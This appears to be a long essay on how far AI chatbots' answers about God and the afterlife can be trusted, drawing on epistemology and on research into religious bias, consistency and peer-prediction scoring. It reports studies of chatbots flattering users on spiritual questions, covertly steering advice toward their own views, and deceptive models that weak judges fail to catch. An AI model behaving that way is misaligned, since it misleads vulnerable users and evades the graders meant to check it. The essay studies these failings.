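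A tool such as Ansari is useful to someone like a Muslim convert in a town without a mosque. Anyone can use it without an account, it can show her the text behind an answer, and it is instructed to encourage users in a mental-health crisis to contact an imam or their community. She should trust it more for the wording of a hadith than for a ruling on her marriage. If she only ever learns from Ansari, nobody will be there to notice when she misunderstands it.

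People who have a teacher may still be getting an AI's words through him. Imams and religious teachers are among the heaviest users of Ansari, which they use to draft sermons and lessons. An opinion piece in the National Catholic Reporter objects to automated preaching on the grounds that a sermon is a personal act of mediation between God's word and God's people. An imam who checks a draft and puts his name to it still takes responsibility for what he preaches, but if he reads it out unchecked, his congregation is unknowingly deferring to the AI.

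The fourth position is least useful to someone who is still deciding whether to join a religion. She can use a tradition's standards to judge whether an answer is faithful to that tradition, but she can't use them to choose between traditions without assuming that one of them is right. A chatbot can explain what Catholics, Muslims and Buddhists believe about death, though it may leave things out. If the religious authorities are right about lived practice, she would learn something different by spending a few months praying, fasting or meditating with people who hold those beliefs.

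## Whether reliability can be judged without checking answers

Suppose a guru in Chennai tells a grieving mother that her daughter has been reborn, and a chatbot tells her that death is probably the end. She needs a way to tell which is more likely to be right. Goldman studied this problem for experts in general, imagining a layperson who hears two supposed experts contradict each other and doesn't trust her own opinions on the subject enough to choose between them. The layperson may still have five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the views of other experts, ratings and credentials, the experts' interests, and their track records.

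### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

An expert's argument helps a layperson directly if she can check its premises and see that the conclusion follows. Goldman thinks laypeople often can't, because much of what experts say is "esoteric", meaning people outside the field can't tell whether it is true. But she could also watch two experts argue. If one answers every point and the other never does, Goldman counts that as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that the first knows more. He is warier of quick, smooth answers, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses give those too.

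A chatbot would probably win this debate because it can reply to everything within seconds. But if it defends rebirth just as well in a new conversation, beating the guru is evidence that it argues well, not that it knows what happens after death.

Agreement among experts can be weaker evidence than it seems, because an expert who only repeats another's view adds no evidence for it. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Even a follower who agrees only 40 percent of the time adds no evidence if he is no more likely to agree when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong. A second believer adds evidence if he reached the belief independently, or if he looked for flaws in the guru's reasons and would have given up the belief had he found one.

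In *When experts disagree*, Coady rejects the principle behind this and argues that Goldman's formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. The number of followers might be evidence in at least one case. If they chose their guru from among many after looking for signs of wisdom, the size of his following is some evidence that he showed those signs. But most people inherit their religion, and most users probably picked their chatbot for help with work or homework.

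Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement. A seminary awards a degree when a student has mastered the methods and facts its teachers consider fundamental. A chatbot might pass the seminary's exams, but even a perfect score would only show that it knows what the teachers believe.

Evidence about interests is more useful, because people can sometimes collect it without knowing any answers. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader who doesn't know which drugs work can still suspect from this gap that money affected the conclusions. A researcher could compare chatbots similarly, for example by testing whether companion apps, which earn more when lonely users stay, promise a reunion after death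 more often than other chatbots do. A large gap would suggest that something besides the evidence was affecting the replies. Finding no gap would be less informative, because all the companies might share a bias. Goldman thinks a bias shared by a whole field is especially hard for outsiders to detect.

He thinks track records may be the best evidence. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check by looking up. Someone who keeps getting such things right must have a method that others lack, especially if there were many ways to be wrong, as when a doctor picks one medicine out of tens of thousands. People with good records can then train others and vouch for them, so a few checked cases can support trust in a whole profession. Track records can't support trust in a chatbot's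 answers about the afterlife, because nobody has a checked case to start from and there is no agreed way to get one. Whether there is an afterlife is also a yes-or-no question, so even a correct answer could be a lucky guess.

In another of Goldman's examples, you can judge someone's reliability without a track record. You are sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. Then you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. You no longer have a reason to believe him, even though you haven't caught him in a mistake. A materialist would say that nobody who describes the afterlife has any way to observe it. A believer would say that some prophets did observe it, and that a chatbot can pass on what they saw. On either view, the chatbot has not observed the afterlife itself.

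### Why moral experts are hard to identify

Philosophers have argued about this problem mostly in connection with ethics. Sarah McGrath, a philosopher at Princeton, explained her view in *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast. You can tell whether a weather app is reliable by going outside, and whether a cobbler is good by wearing the shoes, whatever his theory of shoemaking. But when the utilitarian Peter Singer and the Kantian Christine Korsgaard disagree about what is right, you can decide which of them is more reliable only by using your own moral judgment, which McGrath doesn't count as an independent check. In an earlier paper, quoted in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (Sherman 2014), she specified that the check must be "one not itself subject to significant controversy".

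The philosopher Michael Cholbi described a related puzzle in 2007, called the credentials problem. Moral experts don't need anyone else's expertise, and everyone else knows too little to tell whether a supposed expert's advice on a hard case is correct. Cholbi has also argued that identifying moral experts requires taking sides between moral theories, because an expert has to know the correct or best one. Someone with a terrible sense of direction can still find a good navigator, but Pierson and Gibert point out that a person with terrible moral judgment will tend to pick advisers who share it.

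McGrath considers this a difference of degree. Unrest in a society is some evidence that the society is unjust. Like Enoch, McGrath thinks that repeatedly coming round to someone's moral views is a reason to trust that person on the next question. Some people would add that we can judge advice by how it affects the lives of those who follow it. A woman whose marriage and friendships improve each time she takes her aunt's advice has a reason to keep asking for it.

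Sherman argues instead that people can have reason to think someone is more likely to be wrong even if they can't identify anyone as an expert. McGrath herself accepts that abolitionists could reasonably discount the moral views of people who profited from the slave trade. Profit distorts judgment on many other subjects, so it was fair to expect it to distort moral judgment too, even though nobody had an independent check showing that it did. Sherman also warns against concluding that everyone is equally reliable because nobody can be checked. He thinks that conclusion would push him toward whatever most of the world believes, and so toward doubting that women should be treated as men's equals.

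These replies are much less useful for questions about the afterlife. A family's life may go better after a chatbot persuades them that their daughter is at peace, but that could happen whether or not she is. Coming to agree with the chatbot may show only that it is persuasive. Sherman's reply applies best here, because it relies on evidence of distortion rather than evidence of success. If a company rewarded its chatbot for keeping mourners talking, a mourner could reasonably discount what it told her about the dead.

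### Galileo's telescope and the neighbouring questions

In 1998 the philosopher Robert Cummins compared philosophers' intuitions with Galileo's telescope. When Galileo reported mountains on the moon, his critics could fairly ask whether the lens had produced them. The right response was to point the telescope at objects of known size, shape and distance and see what distortions it introduced. Cummins argued that nobody can do this for intuitions about things like knowledge or justice. The answers used to check intuition can't come from intuition, and there is no point in testing people on cases where everyone already agrees. A complete theory of justice could supply the answers, but anyone who had one would no longer need intuitions. He concluded that philosophical intuition is "epistemologically useless".

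Irikefe's *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions* argues that this standard is too strict because eyesight also fails it, much as Alston argued. An eye specialist who tests your vision relies on her own. Galileo did not meet the standard either. The philosopher Edouard Machery points out that people tested the telescope on things like towers, not on lunar craters, and that Galileo's opponent Martin Horky used this gap to attack his observations.

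In 2012, Jonathan Weinberg and others described a more realistic standard, "extrapolative calibration". The tester first finds some cases in the domain where the answers are known, and then needs to explain why the way the instrument works should make it accurate on the rest. For the telescope, the explanation is optics, since lenses bend light from a tower and light from a crater in the same way.

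Irikefe thinks some philosophical intuitions meet this standard. People are usually good at telling whether a neighbour knows something or is only guessing. They use the same ability to judge a philosopher's imaginary case, provided the events in it could easily happen in the world as it is. Winning a lottery counts, although it is rare, because only a few balls would have to fall differently. Irikefe wouldn't trust intuitions about cases that break the laws of biology or physics, and would let experiments settle even the ordinary cases.

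The same method can test an AI. A researcher would score the AI on questions related to the afterlife that have known answers, such as what the Upanishads contain, whether an argument is valid and what happens in the brain after the heart stops. If it got 95 out of 100, she would then need a reason to expect similar accuracy on other questions. She could expect it on a question about a lesser-known Upanishad because the model learned from texts of that kind. To trust its answer on whether the dead live on, she would have to explain how learning from human writing could make a model accurate about survival after death, which is very far from Irikefe's ordinary cases.

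A bad score would still matter, because a chatbot that invents verses or misses obvious fallacies gives its users good reason to distrust it on harder questions. A good score is less reassuring than it looks. A chatbot that answered every checkable question correctly would score 100 out of 100, even if it were wrong about every basic question that nobody can check. For example, it would say there is no God if there is one, and that the dead don't live on if they do.

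### Consistency and rewording

Forecasting has a milder version of the same difficulty, since nobody can score a forecast about 2028 until 2028. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, looked for errors that show up at once. They gave language models groups of logically related questions and tested whether the answers obeyed ten rules of probability. Four of the rules, with invented answers about religion, look like this:

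| Rule | A chatbot's answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A claim and its denial must add up to 100% | The dead live on: 60%. They don't: 55% | Fails, at 115% |
| Two wordings of one question must get the same answer | "Do the dead live on?": 60%. "Is there life after death?": 45% | Fails by 15 points |
| A claim can't be likelier than something that follows from it | People are reborn: 30%. The dead live on in some form: 60% | Passes |
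| The chance of A, times the chance of B if A is true, must equal the chance of both | God exists: 50%. The dead live on, if God exists: 80%. Both: 40% | Passes |

Paleka and colleagues measured a failure by how much a bettor could be sure of winning from it. If the chatbot had to buy, at its own prices, one ticket that pays $1 if the dead live on and another that pays $1 if they don't, it would pay $1.15 for a pair worth exactly $1. It would lose 15 cents whichever ticket won, so you can calculate the loss without knowing the answer.

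The chatbot's answers can become more accurate without anyone learning the truth. Forecasters often measure error by squaring the gap between a probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The chatbot gave a 60 percent chance that the dead live on and a 55 percent chance that they don't. Its errors add up to 0.463 if the dead live on and 0.563 if they don't. Lowering each answer by 7.5 points, so that they add up to 100 percent, reduces the total error by 0.011 in both cases. The improvement is tiny, and consistent answers can still be very wrong. A chatbot that gave 95 percent to the wrong answer and 5 percent to the right one would be consistent, with a total error of about 1.8.

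Paleka and colleagues tested models from 2024 and found that the more consistent ones tended to be better forecasters. For some rules, including ones about conditional probabilities like the last row of the table, the correlation was above 0.9, while consistency on other rules was a poor guide to accuracy. The researchers could calculate these correlations only because they had questions with known outcomes. They then tried making a forecaster more consistent by adjusting its answers to related questions until they fitted together. It became more consistent on the rules they had optimised for but not on others, and its forecasts became no more accurate. Consistency therefore seems to have been a by-product of whatever made some models better at forecasting. A company could similarly train a chatbot to answer questions about God consistently without making it better informed about them.

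The rewording test is the easiest for an ordinary user to run. She asks the same question in several ways, in separate conversations, and compares the replies. If one wording gets 60 percent and another 45, at least one of the answers must be 7.5 points or more away from the probability the evidence supports. Chatbots' answers to contested questions do shift with the wording, so the test will often reveal an error. But passing it doesn't show that the answers are accurate, because a system that answered "yes" to every question would also pass.

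The inverted chatbot would pass all of these tests because it describes a consistent world, even though that world is not the real one. Logic does force it to be right about some combinations of claims. If there is a God but no afterlife, it will say that there is an afterlife but no God, and it will correctly deny that there are both. But that doesn't help a person who wants to know whether her dead daughter still exists.

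### Grading the arguments

Experts could grade an AI's reasoning when they can't check its conclusion. A panel might include a Hindu theologian, a Christian philosopher and a materialist, who would each grade the same argument on whether the conclusion follows from the premises, whether the premises are stated openly and whether the best objections appear. If graders who disagree about religion all find the same flaw, it is probably real. The organizers can also test the graders by including arguments with deliberate mistakes and seeing who notices them.

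Good marks are harder to interpret, because the panel could give two arguments high marks for reasoning even though their conclusions can't both be true. One argument is that minds depend entirely on brains and brains stop working at death, so minds end at death. Another is that a just God exists and would not leave wrongs unrepaired, but many wrongs are never repaired in this life, so there must be another life. The graders would then disagree about the premises, much as they did before reading the arguments. McGrath makes a similar point about ethics. Singer once proposed that moral experts are people who reason well, understand moral concepts and theories, know the relevant facts and have time to think. Many philosophy professors meet all these conditions and still contradict one another, so some of them must be wrong.

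The computer scientist Wei Dai has argued in online essays that this is a general problem with philosophy. Mathematicians can check proofs and scientists can run experiments, but philosophers have no agreed way to test an argument, and one that has survived every objection so far may fail against the next. This makes it hard to train an AI to be good at philosophy, because the people rewarding its answers can't reliably tell progress from persuasive writing. Dai therefore worries that AI will advance technology much faster than it advances philosophy. OpenAI's October 2026 proof of the Unique Games Conjecture fits this worry, because the program Lean can check the proof and no comparable program can check an argument about God.

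Dai's argument is stronger for positive results than for negative ones. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published two short counterexamples to the view that knowledge is justified true belief, and most philosophers soon rejected that view. More than 60 years later, they still don't agree on what knowledge is. An AI could produce a similar negative result by finding a flaw in a famous argument for or against the afterlife, and readers could confirm the flaw for themselves.

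Grading also becomes less dependable when the AI is more capable than the grader. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) found that language models did worse than random guessing when judging deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Human graders may do better, but they also can't penalize mistakes they don't notice.

### Scoring sources against one another

Qiu and colleagues propose replacing judges with peer prediction, which doesn't require known answers. Economists developed the technique to get honest reports from people whose answers nobody could verify. Each source is scored on how much its answer helps a third party, the "expert", predict another source's answer. The expert can be a much weaker model than the ones it helps to score.

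Suppose two chatbots answer a long list of yes/no questions about religion. Each says "yes" half the time, and when both report their own answers, they agree on 80 percent of the questions. Before seeing the first chatbot's answer, the expert gives a 50 percent chance to whatever the second one will say. Afterwards, it gives 80 percent to the same answer and 20 percent to the opposite one. The score is:

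log₂ (probability of the second answer after seeing the first / probability before)

Agreement therefore earns log₂(0.8 / 0.5), or +0.68, and disagreement earns log₂(0.2 / 0.5), or −1.32. If the second chatbot is honest, the first one's average score depends on what it does:

| What the first chatbot does | How often the two agree | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Reports its own answer | 80% | +0.28 |
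| Answers at random | 50% | −0.32 |
| Reports the opposite of its own answer | 20% | −0.92 |

Answering honestly scores highest under peer prediction, even though nobody knows any of the correct answers. Qiu and colleagues also tested the method on models. They retrained an 8-billion-parameter model that malicious training had made less truthful, using peer prediction scores as the reward. This recovered most of the lost truthfulness, even when the expert was a model about 60 times smaller. Unlike judging, the method became more resistant to deception as the gap in ability grew, and it worked even when the models differed in size by more than 100 times.

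But the score rewards a chatbot for reporting its own answer, which may be wrong. If both chatbots in the example reported the opposite of what they thought, they would still agree 80 percent of the time, and each would still score +0.28. Two chatbots that sincerely believed the wrong answer to every basic question could also earn the highest score. Qiu and colleagues could show that their method improves accuracy because they tested it on questions with known answers. Models often agree on such questions because they have all learned the truth, but they may agree about the afterlife because they have all learned from the same books.

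The basic proof also assumes that all the sources and experts share the same initial expectations about how their answers are related. Qiu and colleagues call this unrealistic and the biggest barrier to using the method. They prove that a large and varied enough pool of sources and experts can make up for differences in outlook, as long as those differences stay within limits. That protects honest reporting among, for example, Hindu, Christian and materialist sources, but it doesn't reveal which of them is right.

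Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) is a method related to peer prediction that works with a single question. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. Suppose everyone predicts that 20 percent of a group will say "yes" when asked whether the dead live on, and 30 percent do. "Yes" then earns log₂(30 / 20), or +0.58, and "no" earns log₂(70 / 80), or −0.19. People earn further points for accurate predictions. Under Prelec's assumptions, which include a large group, people do best by answering honestly if everyone else does, because people who hold an opinion tend to expect it to be more common than others do. The bonus for "yes" shows that belief in an afterlife is more common in the group than its members predicted, perhaps because believers rarely mention it, but has no bearing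 on whether the belief is true.

These methods can catch a chatbot that answers at random or that flatters each user while its peers don't, but they could also penalise a source that is right. Qiu and colleagues note that a well-informed source can score highly even among worse-informed ones, as someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess what mistakes others will make. This works if the well-informed source knows how the truth relates to the usual mistakes. Nobody knows that about the afterlife, so if only one chatbot had the right answer, these methods might not distinguish it from a broken one.

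### What an AI reports about itself

People face a similar problem when a chatbot describes its own inner life. If it says it finds a conversation meaningful, nobody can check whether it does. Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, describes a "credibility trap". If a company trains a model to deny being conscious, to claim consciousness or to sound unsure, the model's replies are suspect because it may only be saying what it was trained to say. The trap also applies to religion, since a chatbot trained to stay neutral about God will sound neutral whether or not the evidence is balanced.

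Petruzella argues that people treat AI systems' reports inconsistently, without claiming that the systems have feelings. Users argue with chatbots, accept their corrections and rely on their answers about history or law, but dismiss anything the chatbots report about their own experience. Petruzella sees this as prejudgment, because people reject the whole subject without examining particular reports. The inconsistency is also convenient, since people take seriously a model's statements of uncertainty, which are useful, and ignore its claims to have experiences, which might create moral obligations.

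Researchers can test some of a model's reports about itself, but not its reports about experience. When a model says it is 80 percent sure of its answers about history, they can count how many are right. When it says it would prefer not to do a task, they can watch what it chooses. They can also plant a pattern in its internal activity and ask whether it notices anything. But no such test can show whether being the model feels like anything. A good record on the testable reports would support its reports about experience only if someone had a theory explaining why a system that can detect its own internal states should also be right about having experiences. Petruzella accepts that claims about facts and claims about experience differ, but considers the difference less decisive than it first appears.

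Questions about God could help separate the two explanations, because a chatbot's answers about God are as hard to check as its reports of feelings but create no obligations toward the chatbot. People who dismiss its reports of feelings because nobody can check them should be equally wary when it tells them that God exists. If they trust it about God but not about itself, they need another reason for the difference. That reason can't be better access, since a chatbot might conceivably have some special access to its own states, while its only information about God and the dead is what people have written or told it.

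## What shapes an AI's answers on faith and meaning

A chatbot's answer about God or the afterlife depends on what people have written, and also on how its company trained it, how the user words the question and what the user seems to believe. Influences like these make an answer weaker evidence if they would have had the same effect whether or not the answer was true. Researchers can detect them without knowing the right answer. For example, they change the user's stated religion, which has no bearing on whether there is an afterlife, and see whether the chatbot's answer changes too.

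### How often chatbots mention religion

In May 2026 the Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI, a group of researchers from Brigham Young, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities, announced its first three papers. Little earlier work existed on the subject. Only 0.2 percent of more than 12,000 research papers on AI bias address religious bias, according to Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026).

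In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) tested whether models bring up religion when a user asks about something else. Their AllFaith benchmark has 150 questions, such as "How can I save my marriage from infidelity?" They put these to 27 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without any instructions or information about the user. Gemini scored each answer from 0, for no religious content, to 4, for mostly religious content. Any score above 0 counted as a mention, so suggesting prayer or a talk with a rabbi was enough. On average, the models mentioned religion in 8.4 percent of their answers.

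Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* compares the models' rates on three topics with how often people in a survey expected religion to come up:

| Topic | People expected religion | Models mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Grief and loss | 59% | 16% |
| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55% | 10% |
| Ethics, such as lying to friends | 45% | 5% |

Wingate and colleagues conclude that models treat religion as a topic for philosophy and overlook the practical help it can offer with things like grief and marriage. Their results don't clearly support this. The table and one part of the text list grief among the topics where models mention religion most, but another part lists it among those where they mention it least.

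The size of the gap also depends on how the researchers chose the questions. They started with 343 and kept the 150 with the greatest mismatch between the survey and the models, so the 8.4 percent doesn't show how often chatbots generally mention religion. Twenty-six of the 150 came from Latter-day Saint materials. The scoring may also have missed some mentions. When a user regretted the past year's mistakes, GPT-5.4 suggested talking to a therapist, a "spiritual advisor" or a mentor, but its answer scored 0.

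The survey is a questionable standard for judging the answers. It asked 1,125 Americans whether they would expect a reference to religion if "two ordinary people", rather than a person and an AI, were discussing each question. Their average rating was close to "maybe". The Wild Hunt's *Study Finds AI Often Omits Religious Perspectives in Ethical Questions* (2026) points out that what people expect to hear may not be the best answer, and that nobody tested whether mentioning religion improves the advice. One benchmark question asks how old the universe is. GPT-5.4 answered about 13.8 billion years, and Wingate and colleagues count not mentioning creation stories as an omission. Adding young-earth creationism would have brought the reply closer to what people expected without making it more accurate.

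Even so, the low rates need explaining. Most of the questions came from real ChatGPT conversations, and the researchers used two AI models to help select only questions for which a strong answer would probably be incomplete without religion or spirituality. So models can apparently recognise that religion is relevant when asked to look for it, but they rarely bring it up themselves. A user who asks about grief and gets an answer that doesn't mention religion shouldn't conclude that religion has nothing to offer, because the chatbot leaves it out most of the time.

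### Advice about changing religion

*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models treat religions alike. In each test, a user who has belonged to one religion all their life feels drawn to another and asks what the model thinks. The 14 options, including atheism and agnosticism, allow 182 such moves. The researchers put all 182 to 20 models, and GPT-5.4 scored the 3,640 replies from 1 (strongly discourages the move) to 7 (strongly encourages it). Six people also rated 28 of the replies, and GPT-5.4's score was within a point of their consensus 88 percent of the time.

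For each religion, the researchers compared the average score for joining it with the average score for leaving it. All 20 models favoured joining Catholicism over leaving it, and all 20 favoured leaving the Jehovah's Witnesses over joining them. Grok 4.20 had the strongest preferences. Its reply to a Catholic drawn to Buddhism scored 2, while its reply to a Buddhist drawn to Catholicism scored 7. *No LLM is Free From Bias*, a 2025 study that used different tests, found a partly similar pattern, with models more often linking Christians, Sikhs and Buddhists to positively worded questions and atheists to negatively worded ones.

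A low score doesn't prove that a model is prejudiced. GPT-5.4 warned a Protestant drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses about shunning and limits on dissent, and a good human adviser might do the same. The user can check the warning by talking to current and former members. It is useful evidence about the risks of joining, but it has little bearing on whether the Witnesses are right about God.

The models agreed much less about most other religions. For nine of the 14 options, no large majority of models leaned either way. For instance, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured Buddhism, while Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4 leaned against it. Differences between models, both overall and in how they treated particular religions, accounted for about 36 percent of the variation in scores. The truth of Buddhism doesn't depend on which chatbot a person asks, so if two chatbots lean opposite ways because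 of its teachings, at least one of them is a poor guide. Someone who uses only one chatbot won't notice the disagreement.

David Wingate, the computer scientist who leads the consortium's research, offered an explanation on a Sinai and Synapses podcast. Early language models were badly antisemitic and Islamophobic, and companies fixed much of the problem after researchers complained. Wingate suspects that nobody made the same effort for the Jehovah's Witnesses, so the models still reflect a lot of hostile writing from the internet. This is a guess, since companies don't publish their training data. If he is right, how a model portrays a religion depends partly on how many people have criticised that religion online and how many have objected to the model's bias.

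### What a neutral answer would be

Israelsen and colleagues think a chatbot could reasonably encourage everyone who wants to change religion, or urge them all to be cautious, as long as it treats all religions the same. Wingate said on the podcast that the goal should be "zero bias", though he accepted that some variation would remain.

A chatbot that met this standard perfectly would give the same advice about Catholicism and Buddhism whichever of them was true, so its advice would be no evidence for either. If one religion had better evidence, an accurate source would favour it and so fall short of the standard. Treating religions alike may still be the best policy for a company whose users disagree about God, but it is a different goal from getting the answer right.

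Neutrality is harder to define for questions about grief or marriage. Leaving religion out can make a secular outlook seem like the default, but including it means choosing which religion to mention. Wingate would like chatbots to add a sentence offering religious perspectives to anyone who wants them. The podcast's host, DZ Kalman, wondered whether it might be easier not to mention religion until a user asks. Wingate and colleagues found almost no mention of religion in the documents that set out how OpenAI's and Anthropic's models should behave, and they suspect the models leave religion out because of how they happened to be trained, not because anyone decided they should.

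A chatbot built for one faith avoids some of these problems because its point of view is explicit. *Is AI really neutral about religion?* (Brown, 2026) describes hyder.ai, which answers from Shia Muslim sources and is designed to point out where scholars disagree. But its makers still have to decide which sources and scholars to include. Christopher Helland, a sociologist of religion, told Brown that "there is no neutral activity online when it comes to AI."

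### Side effects of safety training

Companies train chatbots not to claim that they are conscious, partly because such claims can feed some users' delusions. Kim, Street and colleagues (*Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, 2026) found that safety training may also change what models say about the dead. They altered the internal activity of three small open models in two ways. One change suppressed the effect of safety training, and the other made the models more inclined to say they were conscious. Neither change gave the models new information about the afterlife.

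The researchers then asked the models questions from a long-running survey of Americans, including whether there is life after death. On a scale from −1 for "no" to +1 for "yes", the ordinary models averaged −0.73. Suppressing the safety training moved the average to −0.07, and making the models more inclined to claim consciousness moved it to +0.53, close to the human average of +0.61. Their scores on reasoning tests stayed about the same.

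The altered models' answers were closer to most people's, but that doesn't show they were more accurate. The experiment also doesn't prove that the original "no" was worthless. A drug might make someone doubt what they see even if their eyesight had been good. Training for one purpose seems to have shifted answers on an unrelated subject, which is more worrying. If a model says "no" partly because its company didn't want it to claim feelings, then to that extent its answer is not evidence about the dead. Larger and newer models may not behave the same way, but their users have no easy way to find out.

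### Agreement with the user

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has published the best figures on sycophancy in real religious conversations. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. An automatic grader judged whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, kept its praise in proportion and spoke frankly. The grader found sycophancy in 9 percent of the conversations overall, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. The rate was 18 percent when users pushed back and 9 percent when they didn't.

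Anthropic used these results to train newer models, focusing on relationships because more people asked about them. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor on relationship questions and also improved on other subjects, so the rate for spirituality has probably fallen too. The original 38 percent is hard to interpret. If a user says that her partner is manipulating her, the grader can see that Claude has heard only one side. But there is no agreed fact to point to if she says that her late mother sent her a sign, and the grader could see a reply that simply respects her belief as flattery.

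*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) notes that sycophancy is hard to spot in a single reply to a personal question, which has no known right answer, so it compares AI with people. The 11 models it tested affirmed users' actions 50 percent more often than humans did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In a test of older models, *Beacon* (2025) found that disagreements clustered in questions about ethics and relationships and about systems of belief.

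*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found that most of the sycophancy in SmolLM3, a small open model, appeared before preference training, the stage that rewards a model for answers users like and that people often blame. On open-ended advice questions, the raw model validated the user 37 percent of the time. The rate rose to 81 percent after training on example conversations and was 74 percent in the finished model, which had also gone through preference training. The result comes from one small model, but it suggests that a company could stop rewarding popular answers and still have a chatbot that agrees too much.

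Automatic agreement pushes a reply's likelihood ratio toward 1. Suppose a woman hopes there is an afterlife and is 50 percent sure of it. She asks a chatbot whose own judgment has a likelihood ratio of 2, which is generous on this subject. Going by that judgment, it would say "yes" two-thirds of the time if there is an afterlife and one-third of the time if there isn't. But in some conversations it says "yes" regardless of its judgment, because that is what she hopes to hear.

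| How often it agrees automatically | Ratio for a "yes" | Her belief after "yes" | Her belief after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2 | 67% | 33% |
| 9% of the time | 1.77 | 64% | 33% |
| 38% of the time | 1.35 | 57% | 33% |
| Always | 1 | 50% | It never says "no" |

The middle rows use Anthropic's percentages only as an illustration, since sycophancy in its study included more than automatic agreement. An unwelcome answer keeps its full value because flattery can't have produced it.

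Chatbots don't always adopt the user's opinions. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) reports that language models covertly steer advice toward their own. A chatbot with a settled opinion is at least not repeating the user's, but the value of that opinion depends on where it came from.

### Wording, language and stated faith

Most tests use neutrally worded questions, but people in trouble rarely write that way. *SyPS* (2026) found that sycophancy changes with cues in the user's message, such as confidence, distress or a wish for validation. A test with a single neutral question may therefore underestimate sycophancy toward people like the mother in Chennai, whose questions would be full of such cues.

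Models' preferences between religions seem to be more stable. Israelsen and colleagues tested different wordings on three models and four of the options. In some versions, the user had already decided to convert, had never been very religious, or had a supportive family. The scores shifted, but the religions kept roughly the same relative positions.

Stable answers can still be wrong. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which language models simulated debates between a Christian, a Hindu, a Muslim and a Jew. The Christian won more than a fair share whether the debate was in English, Arabic or Russian. This could be because the Christian had better arguments, or because Christians wrote more of the arguments in the training data.

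The language of the question can also affect how good the answer is. Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues (2025), in *Sacred or Synthetic?*, tested models on rulings from different schools of Islamic law and found that every model did worse in Arabic, even though the Qur'an and much of Islamic scholarship are in Arabic. A school's teachings don't change with the language of the question, so the drop is a loss of accuracy.

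A user's stated faith strongly affects an AI's answers, and often the user wants it to. Kadous and Olsen found that most systems gave better Islamic advice when they were told that the user was a practising Muslim. *FaithfulBench* (2026) uses 49,950 conversations across eight traditions to measure whether an AI's advice upholds the faith the user professes. A chatbot with a perfect score would give Catholic advice to a Catholic and Islamic advice to a Muslim. Both users might be right to trust the advice as an account of their own tradition, but it isn't evidence that their religion is true, because the chatbot would have upheld whichever religion they named.

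### How many sources are twenty chatbots?

All 20 models in the conversion study favoured Catholicism. If each had leaned for or against it by coin toss, the chance of that would have been about one in a million, so something other than chance made them agree. The cause could be that Catholicism is true, but it could also be that the models learned from much of the same text and that several came from the same company.

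Northeastern University's *What philosophical views do AIs take* describes an experiment in which a researcher called Freeborn gave AI models the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which asks professional philosophers where they stand on questions such as whether God exists. Freeborn found that most models often agree with one another even where philosophers don't. This was surprising because companies market models such as Claude and Grok as having different outlooks. Someone who asks several chatbots could conclude that philosophers have settled a question on which they are still divided.

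*How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, an informal experiment, asked five older models how they would answer "if you had opinions". One replied that a being physically identical to a human but without consciousness is conceivable but not really possible, because physicalism probably rules it out. Physicalism, the view that everything is physical, fits badly with the idea of a soul that outlives the body. If many models lean toward physicalism, they will probably also give similar answers to religious questions about the dead, and a user who asks all of them will get several answers that rest on the same assumption.

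The models might agree because they have weighed the arguments better than philosophers have, but shared training is at least as good an explanation.

Statisticians have a formula for how much shared errors reduce the value of asking more sources. Suppose n sources are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. Averaging their answers is then only as good as averaging this many independent sources:

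n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.2, 20 chatbots are worth about four independent sources. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth fewer than two, and adding more never brings the total above two. Nobody can measure this correlation for answers about the afterlife, but it is unlikely to be near zero because the models are trained in similar ways. Someone who has already asked one chatbot would probably learn more from a person who came to their views some other way than from asking 19 more chatbots.

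## How far people follow AI advice they cannot check

A chatbot's biases about religion matter more if people believe what it tells them. In surveys, most Americans want AI to stay out of questions about God. But in experiments, people move toward an AI's advice about as readily as toward a human's, even when they trust the AI less. Nearly all of those experiments concern ethics or everyday problems, so applying their results to the afterlife involves some guesswork.

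### What people say about AI and faith

*AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* reports a November 2025 survey of 1,514 US adults by Barna, a company that polls Americans about religion. Thirty percent agreed that spiritual advice from AI is just as trustworthy as a pastor's, as did 34 percent of practicing Christians, 39 percent of Generation Z and 44 percent of Millennials.

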